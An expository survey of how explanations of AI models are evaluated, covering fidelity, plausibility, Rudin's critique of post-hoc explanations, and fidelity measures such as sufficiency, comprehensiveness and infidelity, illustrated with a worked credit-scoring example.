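# Judging explanations of AI models: fidelity, transparency, interpretability and safety relevance, and how to test them without benchmarks

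## What is being explained, and why the right explanation is rarely known

An explanation of an AI model is a statement, a list of scores, a simpler model or a described mechanism meant to show why the model gave a particular output, or why it behaves as it does. Neural networks need explaining because their rules come from training rather than from a programmer. Training adjusts millions of numbers, or many billions in the largest language models, until the outputs fit the training data. The finished network is a long calculation that hardly anyone can follow, even with the file that lets them run it. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) and interpretability have produced many methods for explaining models, but they have had much less success in showing which of the resulting explanations are right.

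In the United States, a lender that turns down an applicant must by law send a notice giving the "principal reasons" for the refusal. Lenders now use machine-learning models in such decisions, and Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that the law requires the stated reasons to reflect the actual basis of the model's decision, not merely sound sensible. Accurate explanations also matter for safety. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, note that engineers can almost never test a complex system completely, because they cannot list every situation in which it might fail. People then fall back on checking the system's reasoning, which helps only if the explanation they check describes the reasoning the system actually used.

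### Kinds of explanation

Suppose a bank's model gives a loan applicant a score low enough for a refusal. A *feature attribution* gives each input feature a number for its contribution to that one output, such as −0.3 for income, −0.2 for missed payments and +0.1 for years in the same job. The features can also be the pixels of a photograph or the words of a text, and the numbers are then usually shown as a heat map. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) examines a popular way to compute these numbers, the Shapley value from game theory. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the output when that feature switches from a reference value to its actual value, averaged over all the orders in which the features can be switched.

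A *rationale* names a subset of the input as the reason, such as "income and missed payments", without attaching numbers to it. Lenders' notices take this form. Shanklin and colleagues note that people often derive a rationale from an attribution by keeping the few features with the highest scores.

A *simpler stand-in model* imitates the network but is small enough to read, such as a short decision tree or a list of rules ("refuse if income is below 20,000 and the applicant has missed two payments"). It may cover all applicants or only those who resemble the one in question. LIME, one of the best-known explanation methods, does the latter. It samples inputs near the case, records the network's outputs for them, and fits a linear model to the results (Freiesleben and König, 2023, *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*). The linear model's coefficients serve as a feature attribution, so the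 two kinds of explanation overlap.

A *counterfactual* describes a change that would have altered the outcome. For example, if your income had been 4,000 higher, the bank would have granted the loan. A program finds a counterfactual by searching for an input close to the real one for which the model gives the desired output. Which counterfactual is useful depends on what the applicant wants, as Freiesleben and König illustrate with age. A counterfactual about age doesn't help an applicant get the loan next time, because nobody can become younger, but it may be the right one for an applicant who wants to contest the refusal as discriminatory.

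A *mechanistic explanation* describes the internal parts of a network and the steps by which they produce a behaviour. One example is the claim that a unit in a bird classifier detects wings and that the classifier relies on it to tell species apart. Such claims need more support than a correlation. Some units tend to activate when a certain concept is present, but Freiesleben and König consider the match far less impressive than people suppose. They add that removing or altering the supposed wing unit changes the predictions for birds with different wings only slightly or not at all.

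Finally, a language model can supply *its own account*. Asked for 17 times 24, it may write that 17 times 20 is 340, that 17 times 4 is 68, and that the sum is 408. Reasoning text that a model produces before its answer is called chain of thought. It is easy to read, but the network may have calculated the answer differently. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes a more extreme case from earlier systems, in which developers trained a separate text generator on explanations written by people and had it comment on a model's decisions. Because that training rewards resemblance to human explanations, nothing in it ties the comment to the cause of the decision.

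### The four criteria

People judge explanations by several different properties, but often use the same word for them. *Fidelity*, which many papers call "faithfulness", is how accurately an explanation describes the model. *Transparency* is how far a model's parts and workings are open to inspection. *Interpretability* is how far a given person can understand the model or the explanation well enough to predict or reason about the model. *Safety relevance* is how much an explanation, if true, matters for deciding whether a system is safe to train, deploy or rely on. All four differ from *plausibility*, which is how convincing people find an explanation, whether or not it is true.

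### Why there is usually no answer key

A researcher can check a network's diabetes predictions against patients' diagnoses and calculate its accuracy by counting hits and misses over a few hundred patients. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, ran four explanation methods on one positive prediction of this kind and got conflicting results. SHAP, which builds on the Shapley value, ranked glucose first and scored the patient's body mass index as evidence against diabetes. Integrated gradients, which adds up the output's sensitivity to each feature along a path from a reference input to the real one, scored body mass index as evidence for diabetes. The data set can't show which explanation is right, because it contains diagnoses but no information about how the network uses body mass index.

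Every number in a network can be read, but the full calculation is the thing that needs explaining. An explanation leaves out nearly all of it, so people must agree on what an explanation should keep before they can judge whether one is right. For example, the "contribution" of body mass index could mean the effect of deleting it, the effect of changing it slightly, or its average effect in many combinations with other features, and these can differ within the same network. The right explanation is therefore missing partly for lack of a definition and partly for lack of knowledge. *Unifying VXAI*, a review of evaluation methods by Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), stresses the lack of knowledge, since a true reference explanation would require someone to know the model's internal reasoning already. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that anyone who knew that would have no use for the explanation.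 The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also finds no directly observable gold standard for language models' written reasoning.

One approach is to ask people to mark the right reasons. For ERASER, a collection of language tasks, annotators marked the words that count as evidence for each answer. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, reports that even methods with good scores on automatic tests often fail to pick out the marked words. It is unclear whether the methods failed or the models reached their answers from other words.

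Comparing an explanation with what a person would mark on the image can mislead badly in medical imaging. *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (Gilpin, Paley and colleagues, 2022) discusses a heat map for a cancer classifier that highlights the name of the hospital on the image. A radiologist would have outlined tissue, so the heat map scores close to zero against the radiologist's outline, yet it is accurate and exposes a faulty model. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes a milder case, involving boxes that people had drawn around objects in photographs. For a picture of a cabbage butterfly, the paper's method also gave weight to pixels on the leaf, and the leaf may well have contributed to the prediction.

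Annotations of this kind record what people expect a model to use, so DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists comparisons with them under plausibility in its online catalogue of evaluation metrics. Freiesleben and König distinguish a justification, which is a good reason for a decision, from an explanation, which is the actual reason. The difference is clearest when the model is wrong, because there may be no good reason for an annotator to mark. An explanation method has to work on these predictions as well as on correct ones.

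### What it means to test without a benchmark

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) defines a benchmark as a particular combination of test data and a metric that a community of researchers adopts as a shared framework for comparing methods. The test data typically pair each input with the desired output, which is usually called the reference, gold or ground truth (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, 2025). ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, served as a benchmark for computer vision, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, served as one for language models.

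Explanation research has many metrics but lacks known right answers to compare explanations with. Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications that introduce or use such metrics, and sorted the metrics into 41 groups. Freiesleben and König complain that researchers get around the lack of right answers by defining a formal property, building a method that does well on it, and then grading other people's methods by the same property, though those methods were often designed for different purposes. Rawal and colleagues cite a count in which one in three of some 300 papers proposing new methods offered only anecdotal evidence. Here, testing without a benchmark is more demanding than either practice. It means gathering evidence for or against an explanation without comparing it with a list of known right answers.

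Some of that evidence comes from reasoning about the method. If a model's output does not depend on the applicant's postcode, an attribution method should give the postcode a score of zero. A proof can establish whether a given method always does this, for every model and every input. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to proof after finding that none of the experiments they could think of would separate the artefacts of altering the data from faults in the model or the attribution method. Such a proof is only as useful as the axiom behind it, and people still have to argue for the axiom.

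Researchers can also test an explanation without a reference answer by experimenting on the model itself. If a rationale gives three words as the reason for an output, a researcher can delete them and see whether the output changes. Rawal and colleagues object that altered inputs may be unlike anything in the real data, in which case researchers learn little about ordinary cases from the model's response. Their own test, AXE, leaves the inputs unchanged and measures how well the features that an explanation ranks highest can predict the model's outputs across the real data. This avoids unrealistic inputs, but when two features are correlated, either will predict the output, even if the network uses only one.

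Experiments can fail to decide between explanations. Two rule lists might match a network's outputs equally well on every case tried, and a researcher who prefers the shorter list then needs a theoretical argument for why simplicity counts in favour of an explanation. Researchers also need to decide what counts as an explanation of a phenomenon. Freiesleben and König hold that they should use philosophy and formal tools to do this before they study which explanations suit which people, because the number of candidate "explanations" is otherwise unlimited.

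Planting a known answer in a model is an intermediate case. In a procedure that *Local Additive Feature Attribution* credits to Bastings and colleagues, researchers insert certain words into a text classifier's training data as shortcuts to the right label, verify that the trained model uses them, and then see whether an explanation method ranks those words near the top. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, start from artificial pictures of birds with removable parts. They define the true importance of a part, say the wings, as

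*importance of the wings = model's output for the whole bird − model's output for the bird without wings*

and compare explanation methods with that figure. They carried the design over to black-and-white images, tables and time series, tried nine widely used methods, and found significant limitations.

This approach requires checking what the model has learned. A designer can build data in which only the wings distinguish two species, but the model may still have picked up some other cue. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues therefore separate what is true of the data from what is true of the model, and measure the latter. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), a paper on heat maps for image classifiers, uses test images of circles, squares and triangles on busy backgrounds that carry no information about the class. Instead of checking the model, it treats as reasonable the assumption that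 the model's decision depends only on the shape.

Planted answers provide an answer key, but only for models and data prepared for the purpose. We can only infer that a method which succeeds on these will also succeed on an ordinary model. The answer key also depends on how importance is defined. If a classifier can recognise a species from either the beak or the wings alone, removing just one of them changes nothing, so the formula above gives both an importance of zero.

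### Tests with people and tests without

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted evaluations into three levels, and most later work uses their scheme. *Application-grounded* evaluation has real people do the real task: doctors make diagnoses with the explanations in front of them, or pupils use a homework-hint system and then sit a test. *Human-grounded* evaluation also uses people, often members of the public, but gives them a simpler task. In forward simulation, for example, participants see an input with its explanation and have to predict the model's output. *Functionally-grounded* evaluation uses no people and computes a formal measure, such as how few features a model uses. It is the cheapest and by far the most common, while studies on real tasks remain rare.

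*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at the middle, human-grounded level, in which 200 participants predicted how a simulated AI would classify time series. Because the researchers had written the AI's rule, they knew the right explanation and could show each group heat maps that overlapped with it by 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent. Participants predicted less accurately at 70 and 55 per cent than at 100, but no worse at 55 than at 70, and the comparison between 85 and 100 was inconclusive. Some participants predicted the outputs well but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI used.

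User performance is therefore a poor guide to fidelity. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. The highlights contain no information about how the model works, but users soon do better with the tool than without it because the sensible-looking highlights go with the correct outputs.

Tests without people are therefore the main way to check whether an explanation is true of its model, and most of what follows concerns such tests. People matter again for interpretability and for decisions based on an explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim saw functional measures as proxies for human understanding, to be used mainly after experiments with people had validated them. A test of fidelity needs no such validation, because it compares the explanation with the model and does not measure what a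 reader understands.

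## Fidelity: what it means for an explanation to be true of a model

A judge deciding whether to release a prisoner might see a model's prediction that the prisoner will reoffend and an explanation of that prediction. If the explanation is convincing but inaccurate, the judge may rely on reasons that had nothing to do with the prediction, whereas an implausible explanation would at least make the judge suspicious. Jacovi and Goldberg use a case like this to argue for separating fidelity from plausibility, and suggest that a plausible but inaccurate explanation may be the worst outcome.

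### Keeping plausibility out of the test

Jacovi and Goldberg's guidelines for testing fidelity follow from this separation. They advise against asking people to rate the quality of an explanation. Raters who don't already know how the model works have nothing to compare the explanation with, so their ratings measure plausibility. They also cite a study in which even experts put too much trust in explanations.

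The guidelines also exclude human gold labels, since annotators mark what a model should do rather than what it does. In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a language model on RACE, a reading-comprehension test with multiple-choice questions about a document, and it reached 65.7 per cent accuracy. When they replaced the questions with blanks, the model kept its original answer in 64.0 per cent of cases, usually with little loss of confidence. An annotator would surely mark words in the question as essential, so an accurate explanation that gave them little weight would score poorly against those labels.

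When designers call a model inherently interpretable, Jacovi and Goldberg treat this as a claim that needs the same tests as any other explanation. They do so because of what happened with attention, a component of many language models that computes a weight for each word. Researchers took these weights as a ready-made list of the words that mattered, but later experiments cast doubt on that reading.

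### Three assumptions behind existing tests

Without human judgement, researchers need another way to tell whether an explanation matches a model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg found no standard definition of a "reasoning process" and no agreed way to compare two of them. They also found that the tests in use rely on three assumptions, each of which has counterexamples.

The *linearity assumption* is that some parts of the input matter more to the model than others and that each part contributes independently. Heat maps rely on this assumption, as do tests that delete the highest-scoring words to see whether the output changes. It fails when parts of the input work together. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* gives the example of a fact-checking model for which the name "Rodney" matters because it appears in both the claim and the evidence.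 Suppose the match adds 1 to the model's score for "supported". Deleting the name from either the claim or the evidence lowers the score by 1. Deleting it from both also lowers the score by only 1, whereas it would fall by 2 if the contributions were independent.

Under the *prediction assumption*, a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Researchers use it to reject methods whose explanations change sharply when the input changes slightly and the decision stays the same. This can rule out accurate explanations. A decision tree for loans might look at missed payments if income is below 20,000 and at existing debts if it is above. Applicants with incomes of 19,900 and 20,100 may then both be refused, the first for missed payments and the second for debts, so accurate explanations of the two refusals would differ.

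Ju and colleagues raise this objection to an attack on two attribution methods for text. The attack changed fewer than 10 per cent of the words on average and did not change the prediction, yet the rank correlation between the old and new scores dropped by more than 20 per cent. The attackers blamed the attribution methods, but the network's reasoning may have changed too. The unchanged label is only weak evidence against this, because with two possible labels even random reasoning would give the same label half the time.

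Simple arithmetic refutes the *model assumption*, which is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. If the assumption were true, it would justify grading a stand-in model by how often it agrees with the network.

### The same outputs from different processes

Suppose two programs each add two whole numbers from 0 to 99. One stores the sums of all 10,000 pairs in a table and looks up the answer. The other adds the units, carries a 1 if necessary and then adds the tens. The programs give the same answer for every input they accept, but they work in different ways.

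*Output fidelity* is how accurately an explanation predicts the model's outputs. *Process fidelity* is how accurately it describes the computation that produces them. The explanation "it adds the units and carries" has perfect output fidelity for both programs, but it has process fidelity only for the one that carries. Altering the programs reveals the difference. Corrupting one entry in the table makes one sum wrong, while disabling the carry makes 4,500 sums wrong, one for every pair whose units add up to 10 or more.

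The explanation "It returns the sum of the two numbers" can be true of both adding programs because it makes no claim about their steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use three levels of analysis that David Marr introduced in 1982 for machines that process information. The computational level concerns what a system computes and why, the algorithmic level its representations and steps, and the implementation level its physical machinery. The two programs share an explanation at the computational level but need different ones at the algorithmic level. We can't judge whether an explanation is true without knowing which level it describes.

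Ayonrinde and Jaburi place process fidelity at the algorithmic level and define it layer by layer. An explanation must give values *s*ᵢ for the network's internal activations at each layer *i*, and it is accurate to the extent that these match the actual activations *x*ᵢ on inputs from a given data distribution. This is a strict standard, because an explanation such as "it adds the units and carries" gives no such values until someone works out which layers hold the units and the carry, and in what form. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026), which adopts the definition, notes that researchers must first break the network down into meaningful parts.

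Others define fidelity by outputs. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) scores a language model's explanation of its own answer by how much better an observer who has seen the explanation predicts the model's behaviour on related inputs than one who has not. This test needs no theory of the network's parts, and users often want to predict what a model will do. However, an observer who wrongly believed that the table program adds by carrying digits would still predict every sum correctly, so the false explanation would get a perfect score.

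Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, thinks the news organisation ProPublica made the same mistake with COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use for bail and parole. ProPublica fitted a linear model that depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But most models that predict whether people will be arrested after their release from prison depend explicitly on age and criminal history, not on race. Because race correlates with both, a stand-in model could reproduce most of the predictions with a rule about race that the original never uses. COMPAS is proprietary, so Rudin can only say that it may not depend on race beyond those correlations. She would call such stand-ins "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

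### Must a separate explanation be wrong?

Rudin also has a more general argument, which is meant to show that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". It runs as follows:

1. An explanation is a separate model that people can understand and that is supposed to reproduce most of what the black box does.
2. If it were completely accurate about what the black box computes, it would equal the black box.
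3. The black box would then be understandable too, and people could use the explanation in its place.
4. A real black box is too complicated for anyone to understand. Its explanation therefore cannot equal it, and may misrepresent it for some inputs.

She adds that if a stand-in disagrees with the black box 10 per cent of the time, people who can't tell which explanations are wrong have no good reason to trust any of them, or the black box.

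The argument is strong for simple stand-ins that predict an output for every input. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves a formal version, the Complexity Gap Theorem: any explanation significantly simpler than the model must differ from it on some inputs. The paper uses algorithmic information theory, which measures a function's complexity by the length of the shortest program that computes it. If a much shorter program matched the model on every input, the model would also be simple by this measure. The argument does not cover models that are merely secret, which Rudin also calls black boxes, because a company's secret scoring rule might be short enough for an outsider to reconstruct exactly.

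The claim that a completely accurate explanation would equal the black box is harder to defend when the explanation covers only part of a model. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) discusses decision trees too large for anyone to take in as a whole. One applicant's path through such a tree might be "income below 20,000, two missed payments and no guarantor, so refuse". This is exactly true of the tree for everyone who follows that path, though it leaves out all the other branches.

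Philosophers of science distinguish leaving something out from getting it wrong. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) uses "abstraction" to mean describing a component by its inputs and outputs, or other characteristics, without depending on how they arise, and "idealisation" to mean stylising behaviour in some fictional way. "It returns the sum" is an abstraction from both adding programs. A straight line fitted to a curved model is an idealisation because it gives wrong values wherever the two differ. The boundary is not sharp, and *Abstraction, Explanation, and Effective Field Theories* (2025) calls a neat separation of the two itself an idealisation.

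Rudin's conclusion therefore does not extend to explanations that only leave out detail. But an explanation can leave out too much to be useful. Rudin shows two heat maps for a photograph of a dog, one showing the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Both may be accurate about which pixels matter, but neither explains why the network would classify the photograph as a husky rather than a flute.

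Some authors defend explanations that distort the model. Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that explanations of many machine-learning models cannot be strictly true and that researchers should aim for understanding instead. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) replies to Rudin that scientific models idealise too, and still give understanding as long as people know where and how the models depart from the truth. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) accepts a weaker version of this defence, in which people can grasp connections within a model without having an explanation of it.

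The requirement to know where an explanation departs from the model is hard to meet. Physicists know roughly at what speeds Newton's laws stop being accurate. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) found that explainable-AI researchers generally avoided working out where their own approximations fail. Unless someone does, Rudin's point about trust stands, because users of the stand-in that matches the model 90 per cent of the time still don't know which 10 per cent to disregard.

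### Degrees of fidelity

Jacovi and Goldberg agree with Rudin that an explanation loses information, but they draw a different conclusion. If an explanation is simpler than the reasoning it describes, it will fail to match that reasoning on some inputs. A method will then nearly always fail a yes-or-no test if someone searches hard enough for a counterexample. They saw one method after another fail this way in the literature, and considered such tests unproductive because they did not help anyone decide which methods were accurate enough to use.

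They suggest grading fidelity by model and task, since a method might explain a classifier of film reviews well but a question-answering system badly. They also suggest grading it by region of the input space, so that people could rely on a method for certain kinds of cases even if it fails elsewhere.

Dasgupta and colleagues measure fidelity as a matter of degree. If a model labels a picture "savannah" and the explanation is "contains a zebra", they ask how often the model gives the same label to other pictures containing a zebra. The answer depends on which pictures the model is given. They point out that an explanation of an animal recogniser might reasonably ignore marsupials in North America but not in Australia. So even if the model and the explanation stay the same, a fidelity score from one population of pictures may not hold for another.

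A single score can also hide who gets the wrong explanations. Suppose a stand-in matches a lender's model for 90 per cent of applicants, and all the mismatches are among applicants under 25, who make up 12 per cent of applicants. The stand-in is then wrong about five out of six applicants under 25.

Some claims can't be partly true. "The model never uses the applicant's postcode" is false if the postcode changes even one decision. Other claims are harder to classify, such as "it adds" for a network that adds every pair of numbers correctly except one. Taken strictly, that claim is false, but *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) considers reasons for keeping a simpler, less accurate description in such cases. The larger system may treat the wrong answer as an error to correct, and simpler descriptions may be better for prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg leave it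 to other researchers to define when an explanation is accurate enough.

### What readers take an explanation to claim

Even a graded test requires agreement on what the explanation claims. In a later paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg call the requirement of fidelity itself "vague and incomplete". Their main example is a type of text classifier in which a selector highlights some of the words and a predictor receives only those words and chooses the label. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020), Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues built a system of this type, called FRESH, and argued that its highlights are accurate explanations by construction, however complex the predictor is. They are right in the sense that the words outside the highlight cannot reach the predictor.

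Jacovi and Goldberg describe two ways the highlights can still mislead. In one, which they call a Trojan explanation, the selector predicts the label and encodes it in the pattern of highlighting, for example by highlighting the beginning of the text for one label and the end for another. To test whether such patterns carry information, they trained a separate classifier to predict a system's decisions from the positions of the highlights alone. On news articles, where guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time, the classifier was right 35 per cent of the time for FRESH and 41 per cent for an older system. On film-review sentences, it was right only 52 per cent of the time for FRESH, against 50 per cent for guessing. These results don't prove that the predictors used the patterns, but nothing in the design rules it out.

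The other failure is the dominant selector. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a reviewer who found a film about the history of Iran interesting and was disappointed only that it was so short. The selector classifies the review as negative because "Iran" correlates with negative reviews, then highlights only "disappointed". The predictor does receive only that word, but replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" in the review would change the label to positive, which no one could guess from the highlight.

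Jacovi and Goldberg explain the problem using research on how people explain behaviour. People attribute a chain of causes to an action, and they also read an intention into that chain. A reader might take highlighted words for a summary that the system made before deciding, or for evidence that it gathered afterwards to support its decision. The two-part design guarantees neither. They call an explanation aligned if the model behaves as readers of the explanation think it does. An aligned explanation can still be implausible, because a reader may understand exactly what the model did and find its reasons absurd.

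As a remedy, they propose a procedure called predict-select-verify. The predictor labels the full text, the selector picks out some words, and a final step checks that the predictor gives the same label from those words alone. Readers can safely take the highlighted words as evidence that supports the decision, but those words may not have caused it. If the predictor called the film review negative because of "Iran", the word "disappointed" could still pass the check. The procedure would therefore be a poor basis for a lender's notice, which has to give the actual reasons for a refusal.

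Later authors have developed the idea that what an explanation claims depends partly on its readers. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) separates evidence, which has no meaning by itself, from the interpretation someone gives it, and holds that only interpretations can be aligned. Shanklin and colleagues note that a rationale can mean either that the prediction depends on the named features or that those features are enough to support it. If a classifier can recognise a bird from its beak alone or its wings alone, the rationale "the wings" is false if it means that the prediction depends on the wings, but true if it means that the wings are enough. In their view, fidelity requires only that an explanation's claim about the model be correct, and people have to settle what that claim is from the explanation's purpose and use. The model's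 behaviour then determines whether the claim is correct.

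## How fidelity is measured, and why the measures disagree

Most of the common measures score an explanation's fidelity by changing the input, recording how the model's output changes, and comparing that with the change expected from the explanation. Two of these measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, even when every calculation is exact. When they do, an auditor can't say which explanation is more accurate without first choosing a measure.

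### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Two well-known measures apply to rationales. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed them for text classifiers. Both start from *s*(*x*), the probability that the model gives to its predicted class for the input *x*:

*sufficiency = s(x) − s(the rationale alone)*

*comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without the rationale)*

Sufficiency measures whether the words in the rationale are enough to produce the prediction. Suppose a model gives a film review a 0.95 probability of being negative, and the rationale is "dull and far too long". If the probability is 0.90 when only those words remain, sufficiency is 0.05, the drop from 0.95. Lower scores are better, which can be confusing.

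Comprehensiveness measures how much the prediction depends on the words named in the explanation. If deleting them from the review lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.40, comprehensiveness is 0.55. A high number is good, and a negative number means the model became more confident without the words that supposedly explained its prediction.

To apply these measures to an attribution, DeYoung and colleagues keep as many of its top-scoring words as human annotators marked on average for that task. The human annotations therefore still affect the result, but only by setting the length of the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues also average the scores over several lengths, from the top 1 per cent of words to the top 50 per cent.

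DeYoung and colleagues compared attention weights with gradients, which record how sensitive the output is to small changes in each word, and their two measures often gave conflicting results. On five of the seven data sets, gradients did better on comprehensiveness and attention did better on sufficiency, mostly by small margins. On film reviews, for example, gradients scored 0.142 on comprehensiveness and attention scored 0.129. On sufficiency, where lower is better, gradients scored 0.112 and attention scored 0.097. On a fact-checking data set, words ranked at random did as well on sufficiency as words ranked by attention. DeYoung and colleagues did not claim that their measures were the best available, and called the measurement of fidelity an open question.

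Dasgupta and colleagues also use the word "sufficiency", but for a different measure, the one in their zebra example. If a lender's explanation for a refusal is "two missed payments", they would count how many other applicants with two missed payments the model refuses, whereas DeYoung and colleagues would remove everything else from this applicant's record and run the model again.

### A worked credit example

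A small example, using numbers from Shanklin and colleagues, illustrates the disagreement. The model's score is the log-odds of default, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of default to the probability of repayment, so a higher score is worse for the applicant. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, prefer log-odds to probabilities because developers typically fit such models on the log-odds scale.

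The applicant has a short credit history, high utilisation (most of the available credit is in use), a delinquency (a debt paid late) and many recent inquiries from lenders. A short history and high utilisation together add 4 to the score, but neither adds anything alone. Delinquency adds 3 and inquiries add 2.5. A reference applicant has none of these problems, so the refused applicant's score is 9.5 higher. Removing a factor means switching it to the reference applicant's value.

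| Two-factor rationale | Comprehensiveness (drop when removed) | Points retained when only these remain | Sufficiency (9.5 minus points retained) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and utilisation | 4 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Delinquency and either history or utilisation | 7 | 3 | 6.5 |
| Inquiries and either history or utilisation | 6.5 | 2.5 | 7 |
| Delinquency and inquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4 |

The best rationale by comprehensiveness is delinquency with either history or utilisation. Removing either interacting factor removes the joint effect of 4 points, and removing delinquency takes away another 3. The best rationale by sufficiency is delinquency and inquiries, which retain 5.5 points. A short history without high utilisation retains nothing, because the joint effect needs both.

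The rankings would still disagree if we used probabilities instead of log-odds. A higher log-odds score always means a higher probability, so both rankings would stay the same.

### Infidelity

An attribution contains numbers, and a measure can check those too. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, treat an attribution as a prediction of how much the output will change when the input changes. Infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction:

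*infidelity = average of ( I · φ − [s(x) − s(x − I)] )²*

Here *φ* is the list of attribution scores and *I* is a perturbation, a list of the amounts to subtract from the features. The predicted change is *I · φ*, the sum of each amount multiplied by its feature's score. The term in square brackets is the actual change. An infidelity of zero is perfect. Whoever runs the test chooses which perturbations to average over.

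In the credit example, we can code each factor as 1 for the refused applicant and 0 for the reference applicant. For history, utilisation, delinquency and inquiries, in that order, one attribution is (2, 2, 3, 2.5) and another is (4, 4, 3, 2.5). The first splits the joint effect of history and utilisation equally between them, and the second assigns the full joint effect to each.

Suppose the test removes one factor at a time. The score drops by 4, 4, 3 and 2.5, so the attribution (4, 4, 3, 2.5) predicts every change correctly and has an infidelity of 0. The other attribution is wrong by 2 for both history and utilisation, so its infidelity is (4 + 4 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 2.

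If the test removes all four factors at once, the score drops by 9.5. The values in (2, 2, 3, 2.5) add up to 9.5, so that attribution has an infidelity of 0. The values in (4, 4, 3, 2.5) add up to 13.5, which gives an error of 4 and an infidelity of 16. In a test that mixed the two kinds of removal, (4, 4, 3, 2.5) would have the lower infidelity only if fewer than one removal in nine involved all four factors.

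Yeh and colleagues prove in general that the choice of perturbations determines which attribution is best. If the test removes one feature at a time, the best attribution gives each feature the drop in the model's output when that feature is removed. If the test changes each feature by a tiny amount, the best attribution is the gradient. If it removes random groups of features, weighted in a certain way, the best attribution is the Shapley value, the only allocation that satisfies a well-known set of axioms. Yeh and colleagues see this as a strength, because one formula covers many existing methods and researchers can design new ones by choosing new perturbations.

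Rawal and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from similar mathematics. For any measure of this kind, someone can construct the attribution that minimises the error, and it will score best by definition. If the perturbations are Gaussian noise, for instance, that attribution is essentially LIME's. A good score may therefore show only that the method's developers and its testers chose the same perturbations. People can still use the score to answer a definite question about the model, but they have to argue separately that it is the question they need answered.

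### Comparisons, assessment and aggregation

Shanklin and colleagues set out to locate these choices. They write measures of fidelity in a common form with three parts:

- The *comparisons* are the altered inputs that the evaluator compares with the real one.
- The *assessment* is what counts in the explanation's favour in a single comparison, such as a drop in the model's score.
- The *aggregation* combines the assessments into one number, usually by taking their mean.

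They rebuilt eight published measures in this form, and each rebuilt version ranks explanations exactly as the original does.

| Measure | Comparisons | What counts in the explanation's favour | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Inputs with chosen perturbations | Predicted change close to actual change | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Inputs with random sets of features at reference values | Larger attribution totals for sets that cause larger drops | Correlation |
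| Comprehensiveness | Input without the rationale | Large drop in score | One comparison |
| Area over the perturbation curve | Inputs with more and more top-ranked features altered | Large drop in score | Mean |
| Prediction gap on important features (PGI) | Inputs with noise in the top-ranked features | Large change in either direction | Mean |
| Sufficiency | Rationale alone | High remaining score | One comparison |
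| Insertion | Blurred image with more and more top-ranked pixels restored | High score | Mean |
| Prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) | Inputs with noise in all but the top-ranked features | Small change in either direction | Mean |

Comprehensiveness and PGI both disturb the features that the explanation marks as important, but comprehensiveness counts only a fall in the score as good, while PGI counts a rise as equally good. A word that strongly lowered the score could therefore produce a high PGI and a negative comprehensiveness.

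Shanklin and colleagues also prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can all disagree about which attribution is best for the same model output. Their example is a model with four on/off features and three candidate attributions, where each measure ranks a different attribution first. The disagreement doesn't depend on strange behaviour by the model, because switching a feature on never lowers its score.

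### One requirement or several?

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the measures disagree because fidelity is a single but incomplete requirement. It leaves open what an explanation claims about the model, which situations the claim covers and how strictly it has to hold, and each measure fills these gaps differently. There are other possible causes. People may have rival ideas of what fidelity is, as they do with fairness, or the measures may be imperfect instruments for the same quantity, like thermometers that give slightly different readings.

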